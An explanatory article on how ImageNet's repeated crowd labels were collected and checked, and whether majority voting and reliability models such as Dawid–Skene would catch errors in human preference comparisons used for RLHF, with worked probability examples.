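# ImageNet's repeated crowd labels as a way to find errors in human feedback for AI

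## What crowd labels are and how they train AI systems

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. Researchers at Princeton University introduced it in 2009, and computer scientists have since used it to train and test programs that recognise objects. In 2012 a neural network trained on ImageNet beat its rivals by a margin that changed the direction of AI research. ImageNet's makers paid people online to check the pictures, and had several people check each one so that a single person's mistake would not decide its category. AI companies now pay people to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Whether ImageNet's method would also find the errors in those judgments depends largely on why people disagree.

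### Labels and the people who give them

A label is one person's recorded answer to a question about one item. The question might be whether a photograph shows a cat or, if the item is a pair of chatbot answers, which one is better. A labeller is anyone who gives labels (also called an "annotator", "rater" or "crowd worker" in the literature). Where the question has a correct answer, that answer is the ground truth.

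For about two decades the best-known place to buy labels was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses and laboratories paid members of the public to do small tasks. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, dates its launch to late 2005 and says that more than 500,000 people had signed up at one time. Amazon shut the site on September 30, 2026. Two weeks later, another former worker, Krista Pawloski, wrote *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* for In These Times. Pawloski started in 2008 by tagging photographs with as many keywords as possible, so a picture of a cloud also got "sky", "daylight" and "atmosphere". Clients could refuse to pay for finished work, and Pawloski cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. This work has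 since moved to firms such as Outlier, Appen, Mercor and Prolific.

Workers who earn a few cents per task make more money by going faster, so any single answer deserves limited trust. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, were concerned that workers make mistakes, that some ignore the instructions, and that they disagree with each other, especially about narrow categories. Each ImageNet worker saw a definition of a category, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of candidate pictures, and had to say which pictures fit the category. Deng and colleagues show how six randomly chosen workers answered when asked whether three photographs showed a Burmese cat. All six said yes to one photograph, four said yes to another, and three said yes to the third.

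Their remedy was to have several people label the same item independently (repeated labelling) and use the most common answer as its label (majority vote). ImageNet kept a picture only if the majority was convincing.

### Three reasons to disagree about a medical answer

A vote counts every dissenting label the same way, even though labellers dissent for different reasons. Suppose ten labellers have to pick the better of two chatbot answers to someone with a cold who asks whether they need antibiotics now that their mucus has turned green. Answer A is two lines long. It says no, because colds come from viruses, antibiotics don't work on viruses, and the colour of the mucus doesn't change that. It also advises seeing a doctor if the cold lasts more than ten days. Answer B is longer and more sympathetic. It recommends rest and fluids, then says that green mucus is the mark of a bacterial infection,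 which antibiotics will clear. Plenty of people believe this, but it is false.

One of the ten labellers knows all about viruses and means to choose A, but clicks on B. This is a random error, which one labeller makes independently of the others. Skimming also causes random errors. Most of the other nine won't make a mistake on this pair, so they will outvote the one who did.

Now suppose that seven of the ten grew up with the belief about green mucus. They read both answers carefully and choose B because it sounds right. This is a shared error, which many labellers make on the same item for the same reason. B wins the vote although it is wrong, and asking ten more people who grew up with the same belief would make the result look more certain.

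In the remaining case, B doesn't contain the false sentence, so both answers are correct, but A is curt and B is comforting. A labeller who wants the facts quickly chooses A, while one who remembers being ill and frightened chooses B. Neither has made a mistake, because they have a real difference of opinion.

Some of these differences go deeper than others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether human feedback records genuine preferences, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They see this as a fault in the question that better wording might fix. They also warn that some labellers have no opinion and pick an answer only because the task requires one. Such answers would look much like careless ones in the data.

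Better wording will not always help. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts who assessed AI answers for safety disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and averaging their scores could not settle that. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that disagreement can come from ambiguous language, personal interpretation or differing values as well as from noise.

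The awkward part is that a seven-to-three split looks the same on a spreadsheet whichever of these produced it.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

A label saying which of two AI answers is better is a comparison. Comparisons are the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes as the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences. A language model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of human writing. That makes it fluent, but it also picks up whatever is harmful or unpleasant in the writing. RLHF comes afterwards. In its simplest form, Coyne writes, it has four steps:

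1. Labellers compare or rank answers the model has written, by some criterion such as harmlessness.
2. If more than one labeller judged the same answers, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second program that takes in any answer and returns a score.
4. The developer trains the original model by reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

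Step 2 begins with "if" because repeated labelling is optional in RLHF. A developer can run the whole procedure with one label per pair, whereas repeated labelling was the core of ImageNet's quality control. In step 4, the scores apply to answers no labeller has seen, so a mistake in the comparisons can affect answers well beyond the pairs it came from. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip steps 3 and 4 and train the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, but they depend just as heavily on the labels.

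The link between comparisons and scores is usually a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where P is the probability that a labeller picks A. If the reward model gives the curt answer a score of 2 and the kind answer a score of 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P = 1/1.37 = 0.73. In other words, the reward model predicts that 73 labellers in 100 would choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap counts, so scores of 12 and 11 would lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1.

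In training, the developer knows the labels and wants the scores. The standard approach is maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. It proceeds by small corrections. With the gap at 1, a new label for A widens it a little, in proportion to 0.27, the probability the formula had given to the opposite outcome. A label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. So a surprising label pulls almost three times as hard as an expected one. The pulls balance when the predicted share of votes for A equals the actual share. If seven labellers out of ten chose A, that happens at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. (A real reward model has to fit many thousands of pairs at once, so no single pair gets exactly the gap it would have by itself.)

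The gap of 0.85 is the same whether the three votes for B were misclicks or came from people who wanted some sympathy. If seven labellers had instead believed the story about green mucus and voted for B, the gap would be 0.85 in favour of the false answer, and reinforcement learning would push the chatbot towards recommending antibiotics for colds. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that fitting scores in this way assumes that differing labels are all noisy readings of one true preference. That assumption fits the misclicks but fits everything else in the example poorly.

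Taking a majority vote before training discards even more information. If the developer reduces a seven-to-three vote to the single label "A", the reward model receives the same label it would have received from a unanimous ten. Coyne notes that a developer could use the percentage instead, and that the right choice depends on what the labels are for.

### How much two labellers agree

Developers want some idea of how good labels are before using them. Coyne describes two common checks. One compares labels with the designers' own answers. Items with known answers that are mixed into the work to test labellers are called gold questions. The other check measures how well labellers agree with one another, which requires no known answers.

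The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians each sort 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate during labour into normal and abnormal. One calls 6 abnormal and the other calls 9. They agree on 17 recordings, 6 abnormal and 11 normal, so the agreement rate is 85%.

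Part of that is luck. Imagine that both doctors sorted the recordings blindfold and kept only their habits, one calling 30% abnormal and the other 45%. They would both say "abnormal" on 0.30 × 0.45 of the recordings and both say "normal" on 0.70 × 0.55 of them, which comes to 52% agreement with no skill at all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds this, as a fraction of the most it could:

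kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If two labellers each mark 95% of chatbot answers "harmless" at random, they agree on about 90% of items, but kappa is zero. The problem is milder with comparisons. If the better answer is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, two people clicking at random agree about half the time, so an agreement rate of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

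With more than two labellers, Vanbelle and colleagues explain, the usual practice is to average over all pairs of them. Deng and colleagues' six workers make fifteen pairs. On the three Burmese cat photographs, 6, 7 and 15 of those pairs agree, which averages out at 62%. (Three photographs are far too few to judge anyone by, and the example was there to show people disagreeing.)

Neither the agreement rate nor kappa measures whether the labellers are right. If nine of ten labellers choose B because they believe the story about green mucus, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree. Most developers would be pleased with that 80% agreement rate, even though the majority label would be false.

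### A named thing and a better answer

ImageNet's workers had to say whether an image showed a named thing, while people who compare an AI system's answers have to say which one is better. Most of the argument over whether ImageNet's method would also work for these comparisons is about this difference.

Whether the cat in the photograph is a Burmese has a right answer. Even if six workers split evenly, someone who knows the breed could probably settle it, and a worker in the minority of a large vote has most likely made a mistake. Comparing two AI responses mixes factual questions like this with questions of judgment. Whether antibiotics cure colds is a factual question, but how much comfort a sick person should get along with the facts has no right answer, or at least none that an expert could look up. A labeller whom everyone else outvotes may have been careless, but may also be the only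 one who knew that antibiotics don't work on viruses.

Not all comparisons are matters of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues, who are critical of current practice, accept that combining labels works when labellers understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and answer through an interface that doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one meet these conditions, and that the problems are mostly in judgments about values. How a developer should treat an outvoted labeller also depends on the labeller's role. Coyne distinguishes between labellers who stand in for the developer, those who serve as witnesses to the facts and those who represent the public.

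People disagree about the value of repeated labels. Some hold that they expose mistakes, because labellers working independently seldom make the same one, so a lone dissenting label marks an item worth checking. Others object that voting misses the mistakes labellers share, however many people vote. Some researchers treat disagreement as information about the question or the people answering it, which voting discards. Others would rather spend the money for a second label on labelling a new item, because a model trained on enough examples can tolerate many wrong labels.

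## How ImageNet was labelled, and whether each image got three labels

ImageNet's makers chose a category, searched the web for pictures of it, and paid people to remove the ones that didn't fit, rather than asking anyone what each picture showed. The number of people who judged each picture depended on how hard the category was to recognise, though popular accounts say every image got three labels. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the method for chatbot answers, because three labels per item would be more than easy items need and too few for hard ones.

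### Candidates from search engines

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words with the same meaning into synsets, each with a definition. "Cougar" and "puma" belong to one synset. WordNet's noun synsets, about 80,000 in all, are arranged from general to specific, so "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". Deng and colleagues wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of these synsets. Their 2009 version had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 synsets. By the autumn of 2011, ImageNet had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 synsets, according to Jia Deng's doctoral thesis, *Large Scale Visual Recognition* (2012).

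To find candidate images, the team sent each synset's synonyms to several image search engines. A search engine returned at most a thousand pictures per query, so the team wrote more queries. WordNet defines a whippet as a small dog of the greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated their queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average.

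Most of these candidate images were wrong. Deng and colleagues put the average accuracy of image search at about 10%, though it varied enormously between categories. Fei-Fei Li, the project's leader, gave figures for mammals in her 2010 slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*. On average, 26% of the candidates for a given mammal showed that animal, ranging from 80% for the bottlenose dolphin to 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

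The ImageNet team considered using software to help with the sorting but dropped the idea. In their 2017 talk *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng explain that a dataset made by machines could only match the best algorithms of the time, and they wanted ImageNet to go beyond those.

### What the workers did

Workers on Mechanical Turk looked through the candidate images and clicked on the ones that fitted. Deng and colleagues wanted variety, so they encouraged workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden, was one of several, or was in a cluttered scene.

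Each submission covered 250 pictures. Deng writes that workers sent in up to 5,000 submissions a day at the busiest time, which comes to 1.25 million yes-or-no labels. Li and Deng count 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010.

Some workers clicked without looking. To catch them, the team mixed in gold questions and refused to pay for plainly unacceptable submissions. It rejected about 10% of all submissions, and Deng attributes these rejections to spammers.

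### How many votes a picture needed

Gold questions remove the worst workers, but honest workers also make mistakes, and they make more on some categories than on others. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but far fewer people can tell a Burmese from other brown cats. Deng and colleagues thought a good consensus might need five workers for the label "Burmese cat" and many fewer for "cat".

The ImageNet team used a pilot to estimate how many votes each synset's images needed, because setting the number by hand for thousands of synsets would have been impractical. For each synset, at least ten workers voted on every image in a random sample of the candidates. From these votes, the team calculated the probability that an image with a given combination of yes and no votes was a good one, and used this as its confidence score. Workers then voted on each remaining candidate until its score reached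 a preset threshold.

Deng and colleagues published part of the table for two synsets:

| Yes votes | No votes | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The team's description of the method doesn't give the confidence threshold, so suppose it is 0.95. If the first worker says yes to a candidate image for "cat", the confidence is 0.85. If the second worker also says yes, the confidence rises to 0.97 and voting stops, so the image gets two labels.

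A candidate image for "Burmese cat" with the same two yes votes scores only 0.83. A third yes raises the score to 0.90, which is still too low, so the image needs at least a fourth label. The table gives a one in ten chance that the image is bad even when all three people said yes.

A no vote cancels a yes vote almost exactly. After two yes votes and one no, the confidence that an image matches its category is 0.85 for "cat" and 0.68 for "Burmese cat". These scores are almost the same as after a single yes, so the team would have learned about as much from three labels as from one.

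The published description is vaguer about bad pictures. It gives one confidence threshold and doesn't explain when workers stopped voting on a candidate that kept getting "no" votes. Presumably a very low confidence also ended the vote. Two "no" votes lower the confidence for a "cat" candidate to 0.02, and paying for more votes would have made little sense when so many candidates were bad.

The team also used the votes to find out which categories were hard. For some synsets no picture at all won a majority, and Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that photographs couldn't easily illustrate the category. (One of their examples of a synset that is difficult to illustrate is "two-year-old horse".) A 2009 poster by the ImageNet team, *Construction and Analysis of a Large Scale Image Ontology*, turns this into a measurement. If f is the share of workers who say yes to a picture, its score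 is

d = −(f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f))

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split evenly. A picture with eight yes votes out of ten scores 0.72, one with three scores 0.88, and one that all ten workers rejected scores 0. The average over a synset's pictures shows how hard it is to recognise. The easier synsets tended to be at the level of everyday names such as "bird", as opposed to "sparrow" or "vertebrate". So even in 2009 the people who built ImageNet did not treat every split vote as carelessness. They thought some of the disagreement came from the question.

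### What made a picture good

The confidence score is the probability that a picture is good, so its meaning depends on how the team decided which pilot pictures were good. The 2009 paper doesn't explain this. If a cat breeder had checked the pilot pictures, a confidence of 0.90 would mean a 90% chance that the animal really was a Burmese.

Deng's thesis, which sets out the probability model behind the table, defines a good picture differently, as one that more than half of the workers would say yes to. The team estimated that share from the pilot votes. The table therefore measures agreement with the crowd. A confidence of 0.90 means a 90% chance that most workers would call the animal a Burmese.

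The two meanings hardly differ for "cat", since most people identify cats correctly, but they can differ for narrow categories such as "Burmese cat". Suppose most workers mistake a Tonkinese, a related breed, for a Burmese. The Tonkinese then counts as a good picture of a Burmese under the pilot votes, and the table correctly predicts that the next workers will also say yes.

The gold questions don't help here, because they came from the same votes. According to Deng, the known good and bad pictures were those with high confidence in the pilot. They would expose someone who clicked at random, but not a belief that most workers held. A worker who knew better than the others might have done worse on them.

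The team found one error that workers shared, and dealt with it by other means. Li explains that some workers didn't read or understand the definitions, which was a problem because many words have several meanings. In one WordNet synset, a "keyboard" is a holder with hooks for hanging up keys. In another, a "box" is a marked area on a ball field where the batter or a coach stands. Workers who skip the first definition will make the same mistake and click on computer keyboards.

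The ImageNet team addressed this with a quiz on the definition, to make sure that workers had read it. Of all the checks in the pipeline, this one most directly addresses shared errors, and it doesn't rely on voting. The quiz was possible because someone on the team had noticed the problem and knew the right answer, so the team could not have written one about a misunderstanding it shared with the workers.

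### The 99.7% check

Deng and colleagues checked the finished dataset by having a separate group of people judge every picture in 80 synsets, sampled at random from different levels of the hierarchy. On average, 99.7% of the pictures were in the right synset. Deng adds that the 80 synsets came from the mammal and vehicle branches and had at least 500 pictures each, so the group must have judged at least 40,000 pictures.

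Three wrong pictures in a thousand is very good for a collection built from search results that were mostly wrong. But this is a precision of 99.7%, the share of the pictures ImageNet kept that belonged there, and it doesn't count good pictures that the workers threw away. Losing those hardly matters for training a program to recognise cats, because there are always more pictures of cats. It might matter if the workers mainly threw away the unusual ones.

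The sample also leaves out the synsets where labelling errors were most likely. Only a little over half of all synsets had more than 500 pictures. Many of those with fewer are obscure (the team gives "vespertilian bat" as an example), and workers are bad at identifying obscure animals. The team also doesn't say who the judges were. If they knew no more about cat breeds than the workers did, they would have made the same mistake about the Tonkinese.

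If the table is accurate, a threshold of 0.95 would accept cat pictures at 0.97, and about 3% of those would be bad. For only 0.3% to be bad, the real threshold must have been well above 0.95, the judges must have been more lenient than the crowd, or the table's probabilities must have been too low. A higher threshold seems the most likely explanation, and it would mean that even a picture of an ordinary cat often needed at least three yes votes.

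The team's other figures are less precise. The ImageNet poster puts average accuracy at more than 97%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports no new measurement for the 1,000 categories of the annual contest that made ImageNet famous. It says only that accuracy should be similar because the procedure had not changed. Later researchers who checked the contest's pictures found many more errors than three in a thousand.

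Deng and colleagues also tested whether the cleaning was useful. For 16 kinds of animal, they used a simple program that identifies a test picture by finding the 100 most similar pictures in a collection and counting which categories they come from. The program did better with the cleaned collection than with the raw search results. This is evidence that having people check the pictures helps, but it doesn't show that several people are better than one, because nobody had checked the raw search results.

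### One question about each picture

The 99.7% figure also measures only whether an image fits its assigned label, not whether other labels would fit too. A search query had already proposed a label for every candidate image, and workers could only accept or reject it. If a search for "cat" returned a photograph of a cat asleep on a piano, workers would correctly accept it, and it would enter ImageNet as a cat without anyone being asked about the piano. The instruction to accept cluttered scenes made such pictures more common, and the judges in the 99.7% check would have had no reason to object to them.

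Asking what else was in each picture would have been very expensive, as the team learned when it later organised a contest in which programs had to find every object in a scene. Li and Deng calculate that checking 400,000 images for 200 kinds of object would take 80 million questions. They reduced the number by asking general questions first, because a picture with no animals needs no questions about cats, dogs or horses. Checking all 14.2 million pictures in ImageNet for each of its 21,841 synsets would have taken about 310 billion questions, even with only one answer to each.

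If a photograph shows a cat and a piano but is labelled only "cat", a program that answers "piano" will be marked wrong, no matter how many people agree that the photograph shows a cat.

### Where the number three came from

An early source for the number three is a calculation in Li's 2010 slides of how long the work would have taken without crowd workers. With 40,000 synsets and 10,000 candidate pictures for each, there would be 400 million pictures to check. The slide lists "2-5" people per picture and uses three in the calculation. At two pictures a second, checking each one three times would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break.

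So the figure of three labels per image was a convenient value chosen from a range to make an estimate. Li and Deng present the same estimate under the heading of their first attempt, in which undergraduates would have checked the images. The team dropped that plan before turning to Mechanical Turk, so the estimate can't be a record of what Mechanical Turk workers did.

Deng's thesis also gives an estimate of 19 years, but from different numbers. It assumes 30,000 categories, 1,000 pictures for each, ten candidates for every picture kept, and half a second per candidate. It has no factor for repeated labels because it assumes a person who never makes mistakes. Those numbers come to about 4.8 years. Going back to the older estimate's 40,000 categories and three labels per candidate multiplies the result by four, which gives 19 years. Most likely, someone changed the assumptions but kept the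 total from the older estimate.

The claim about the finished collection came later, in November 2024, when the journalist Timothy Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that the team could afford to have three people view each of the roughly 14 million pictures that ended up in ImageNet. An online encyclopedia has since repeated this. Lee's article draws on Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See*, and the sentence just before the claim quotes Li on the laboratory's two years "on the knife-edge of our finances", but the part about three people is in Lee's own words. A reader's review on Douban, a Chinese book site, includes Li's full sentence about the finances, which doesn't mention a number of labels. Li may give the number elsewhere in the book, but Lee doesn't quote a passage that does.

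An average of three labels per candidate image is possible. Deng writes that by 2012 the team had put 160 million of the 353 million candidates it had collected through Mechanical Turk. Three labels on each would make 480 million, which workers could have supplied in about 13 months at the peak rate of 1.25 million a day. But the team must have paid for more than three labels per image in ImageNet, because it kept only about one candidate in eleven. Even with a single label per candidate, it paid for about eleven labels for every image it kept.

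No document from the team describes three labels per image as the rule. The ImageNet poster mentions "multiple annotations for each image". The 2009 paper, the thesis and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* all describe the same procedure, with a pilot, a table for each synset and a threshold. Deng notes that fewer voters were needed when the category was familiar. The record indicates that several people judged a typical picture, that pictures in the pilot got ten labels or more, and that the number for the rest rose with the difficulty of the category.

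The table shows what would have happened if each image had been given three labels and accepted by majority vote. A "Burmese cat" picture with two yes votes and one no would have been accepted at a confidence of 0.68, so about one in three such pictures would have been wrongly labelled even by the crowd's own standard. A "cat" picture would already have reached 0.97 after two yes votes, and a third yes would have raised it to 0.99.

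## The view that repeated labels expose mistakes

The case for copying ImageNet's method is that most random errors show up as disagreements. With only one comparison per pair of chatbot answers, a developer can't tell a misclick from a considered choice. Collecting three lets the developer see where labellers disagree and check those pairs again. How much this helps depends on how often labellers are right and whether their mistakes are independent.

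### Three labellers who are each right 80% of the time

Take 1,000 questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, and three labellers who each get 80% of such questions right. Suppose that their mistakes are independent, so that knowing one labeller got a question wrong doesn't help predict whether another did. The chance that all three are right is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

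| Outcome | Chance | Questions out of 1,000 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right | 0.8³ | 512 | right |
| Two right, one wrong | 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 | 384 | right |
| One right, two wrong | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² | 96 | wrong |
| Three wrong | 0.2³ | 8 | wrong |

The majority is right on 896 of the 1,000 questions (89.6%), compared with 80% for a single labeller. The labellers are unanimous on 520 questions and wrong on only 8 of those (1.5%). They split on the other 480, and there the majority is right on 384 (80%), the same rate as a single labeller.

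One label from such a person puts the odds that its answer is right at 4 to 1. Each further label for that answer multiplies the odds by four, and each label against it divides them by four. Two labels for an answer and one against it therefore leave the odds at 4 to 1, the same as after a single label, while three labels for it raise them to 64 to 1. Opposing labels cancel in this way at any level of accuracy, provided the labellers are equally good.

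A split is therefore a good reason to review an item instead of accepting the majority label. An expert who rechecks the 480 split questions will correct 96 of them, or one in five. Checking 480 random questions from a set with one label each would find just as many mistakes, because a 2–1 majority is wrong as often as a single label. The extra labels help by letting the expert skip the other 520 questions. If the expert makes no mistakes, the review leaves an error rate of 0.8%, compared with 20% for single labels.

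A developer can save money by asking two people first and a third only if they disagree. This takes 2.32 labels per question on average and produces the same majority answers, since a third vote can't change the result when the first two match. But it misses more mistakes, because two labellers agree on a wrong answer 40 times in 1,000, while three all agree on one only 8 times.

The 80% is an assumption, but a small experiment suggests that it is plausible for chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and repeated some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 68% of the 75 repeated comparisons. Someone who picks the answer they really prefer 80% of the time, and errs at random otherwise, would repeat their choice 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

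The exact match is a coincidence. With only 75 comparisons, the true accuracy could be from about 69% to 88%, and some people may have changed their minds or had little preference between the answers. Still, differences in taste between people can't explain these disagreements, because each person was disagreeing with themselves.

Adding labellers makes the majority label more accurate if they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this for voters in 1785, in what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem, and showed that the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With labellers who are each right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time and a majority of seven 96.7%. Accuracy rises much more slowly with weaker labellers, and seven who are each right 60% of the time reach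 only 71%. If each is right less than half the time, adding labellers makes the majority less accurate, so seven who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 29% of the time.

### Whether ImageNet's votes behaved this way

ImageNet's confidence table can be used to roughly test the arithmetic on real votes. If votes are independent evidence, each yes vote should multiply the odds that a picture is good by the same amount, however many yes votes came before it.

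In the table that Deng and colleagues published, one yes vote gives a "cat" candidate a confidence of 0.85, or odds of 5.7 to 1. If the odds start even, and each yes multiplies them by 5.7 while each no divides them by 5.7, then two yes votes make the odds 32 to 1, a confidence of 0.97. For "Burmese cat", one yes gives a confidence of 0.69, so the multiplier is 2.2.

| Votes | "Cat", predicted | "Cat", published | "Burmese cat", predicted | "Burmese cat", published |
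|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes, 0 no | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 3 yes, 0 no | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

That is a close fit for a model with one number per category, but the fit is worse for pictures that got only "no" votes. The model predicts 0.15 for a "cat" candidate after one no vote, but the published figure is 0.07. Starting from lower odds would fix this and be more realistic, given how many search results were bad, but it would make the predictions for two or three yes votes too high.

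The small gap at three yes votes for "Burmese cat" matters more than the others because it shows that a third person's agreement was weaker evidence than a second person's. The second yes multiplied the odds by 2.2 and the third by only 1.8. Rounding in the published figures can't explain this difference, though it could hide a similar one for "cat". The choice of starting odds can't explain it either, because it affects only the first vote. Some pictures are easier to judge than others, which would produce this pattern. So would a mistaken idea of what a Burmese looks like, if many workers shared it.

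Even here, the independent model's estimate is only slightly too low. It predicts that 8% of unanimous "Burmese cat" pictures are bad, and the table shows 10%. But the table measures agreement with the crowd, so the test can't detect a mistake that most workers made.

### Estimating who is reliable

A plain majority vote gives careful and careless labellers the same weight. Gold questions, whose answers are already known, can help tell them apart. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the answers. Their problem came from medicine, where many details in a patient's record can be wrong and the true version may not be available.

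Dawid and Skene's method estimates both the right answers and how reliable each labeller is. It starts with a guess at one and uses it to estimate the other. It then goes back and forth, checking labellers against the current answers and weighting their votes by reliability to get better answers, until the estimates settle. Labelling services still use the method. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published code for it in *Understanding Annotation Consolidation*, as has the crowdsourcing company Toloka separately.

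Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each label six pictures as Burmese or not. They all agree on pictures 1 and 2. Cal disagrees with the other two on pictures 3, 4 and 5, and Ann disagrees with the other two on picture 6. In a majority vote, the last four pictures look equally doubtful.

AWS starts by assuming that everyone is right 70% of the time, which gives each vote odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. On pictures 1 and 2, the majority's answer has odds of 2.33³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93. On each split picture, its probability is 0.70.

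The last step of the first round is to estimate each labeller's reliability as the average probability that their answers were right. Ann was in the majority on the first five pictures and in the minority on the sixth, so her estimated reliability is (0.93 + 0.93 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.30) / 6 = 0.71. Ben, who was always in the majority, gets 0.78, and Cal gets 0.58.

In the second round, the weights of their votes are no longer equal but 2.44 for Ann, 3.46 for Ben and 1.36 for Cal. On pictures 3 to 5, Ann and Ben disagree with Cal, so the odds that the majority is right are 2.44 × 3.46 / 1.36, or 6.2 to 1. On picture 6, Ben and Cal disagree with Ann, so the odds are 3.46 × 1.36 / 2.44, or 1.9 to 1. Averaging again gives each person a new reliability.

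| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right on pictures 1 and 2 | | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Majority right on pictures 3, 4 and 5 | | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Majority right on picture 6 | | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Ann's reliability | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Ben's reliability | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Cal's reliability | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

After two rounds Cal's votes count for about as much as a coin toss. The majorities that Cal voted against are now fairly safe, and picture 6, where the majority needed Cal's vote, is the obvious one to review. By the fourth round its probability is down to 0.49. (This is a simplified version. The full method gives each labeller a table of error rates, so it can tell someone who accepts every brown cat as a Burmese from someone who rejects them all.)

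Six pictures are far too few to conclude that Cal is unreliable. AWS reduces the risk of misjudging a worker by blending each worker's estimated error rates with the average for all workers.

It may seem suspicious that agreement alone can reveal accuracy, but for two-answer questions the reason is short. Call a labeller's edge 2p − 1, where p is the share of questions they get right, so that a coin tosser has an edge of 0 and someone who is never wrong has an edge of 1. If two labellers make independent mistakes and agree on a share a of the questions, then

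2a − 1 = (first labeller's edge) × (second labeller's edge)

If Ann and Ben agree on 74% of thousands of pictures, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%, the products of each pair's edges are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is Ann's edge squared. Her edge is therefore 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal.

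The calculation needs at least three labellers, because two provide only one equation for two unknowns. This is a better argument for using three than any in ImageNet's own documents. The square root can also be negative, and an edge of −0.8 fits the labels just as well. That would mean that Ann is wrong 90% of the time and that Ben and Cal are usually wrong too. To rule this out, someone has to assume that most labellers do better than chance, or check a few answers.

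Combining repeated labels recovers a good deal of accuracy in tests on real labels. Slides from a tutorial at EACL (2021), a computational linguistics conference, describe labellers who judged whether one sentence followed from another. Compared with experts, they recognised 80% of the cases where it did and 66% of the cases where it didn't. A model that combined their labels matched the experts on 709 of 800 items, or about 89%. The model was simpler than Dawid and Skene's and treated all the labellers alike.

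Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) point out in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that Dawid and Skene's method leaves out how hard each item is, and they include difficulty in their own model. The omission matters for pictures like the Burmese cats, where the third yes was weaker evidence than the second. Weighting also doesn't always help. In *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models*, Shimizu and Wakabayashi (2022) trained image and text classifiers on simulated labels and got similar results with Dawid and Skene's weights and with a plain majority vote. In most of their tests, it was better not to repeat labels at all.

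### A reliability score for people who compare answers

Dawid and Skene's idea carries over to comparisons with a small change to the Bradley–Terry formula. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, call their version Crowd-BT. Write P for the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, and q for the probability that a particular labeller reports the true preference. Then

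P(this labeller picks A) = q × P + (1 − q) × (1 − P)

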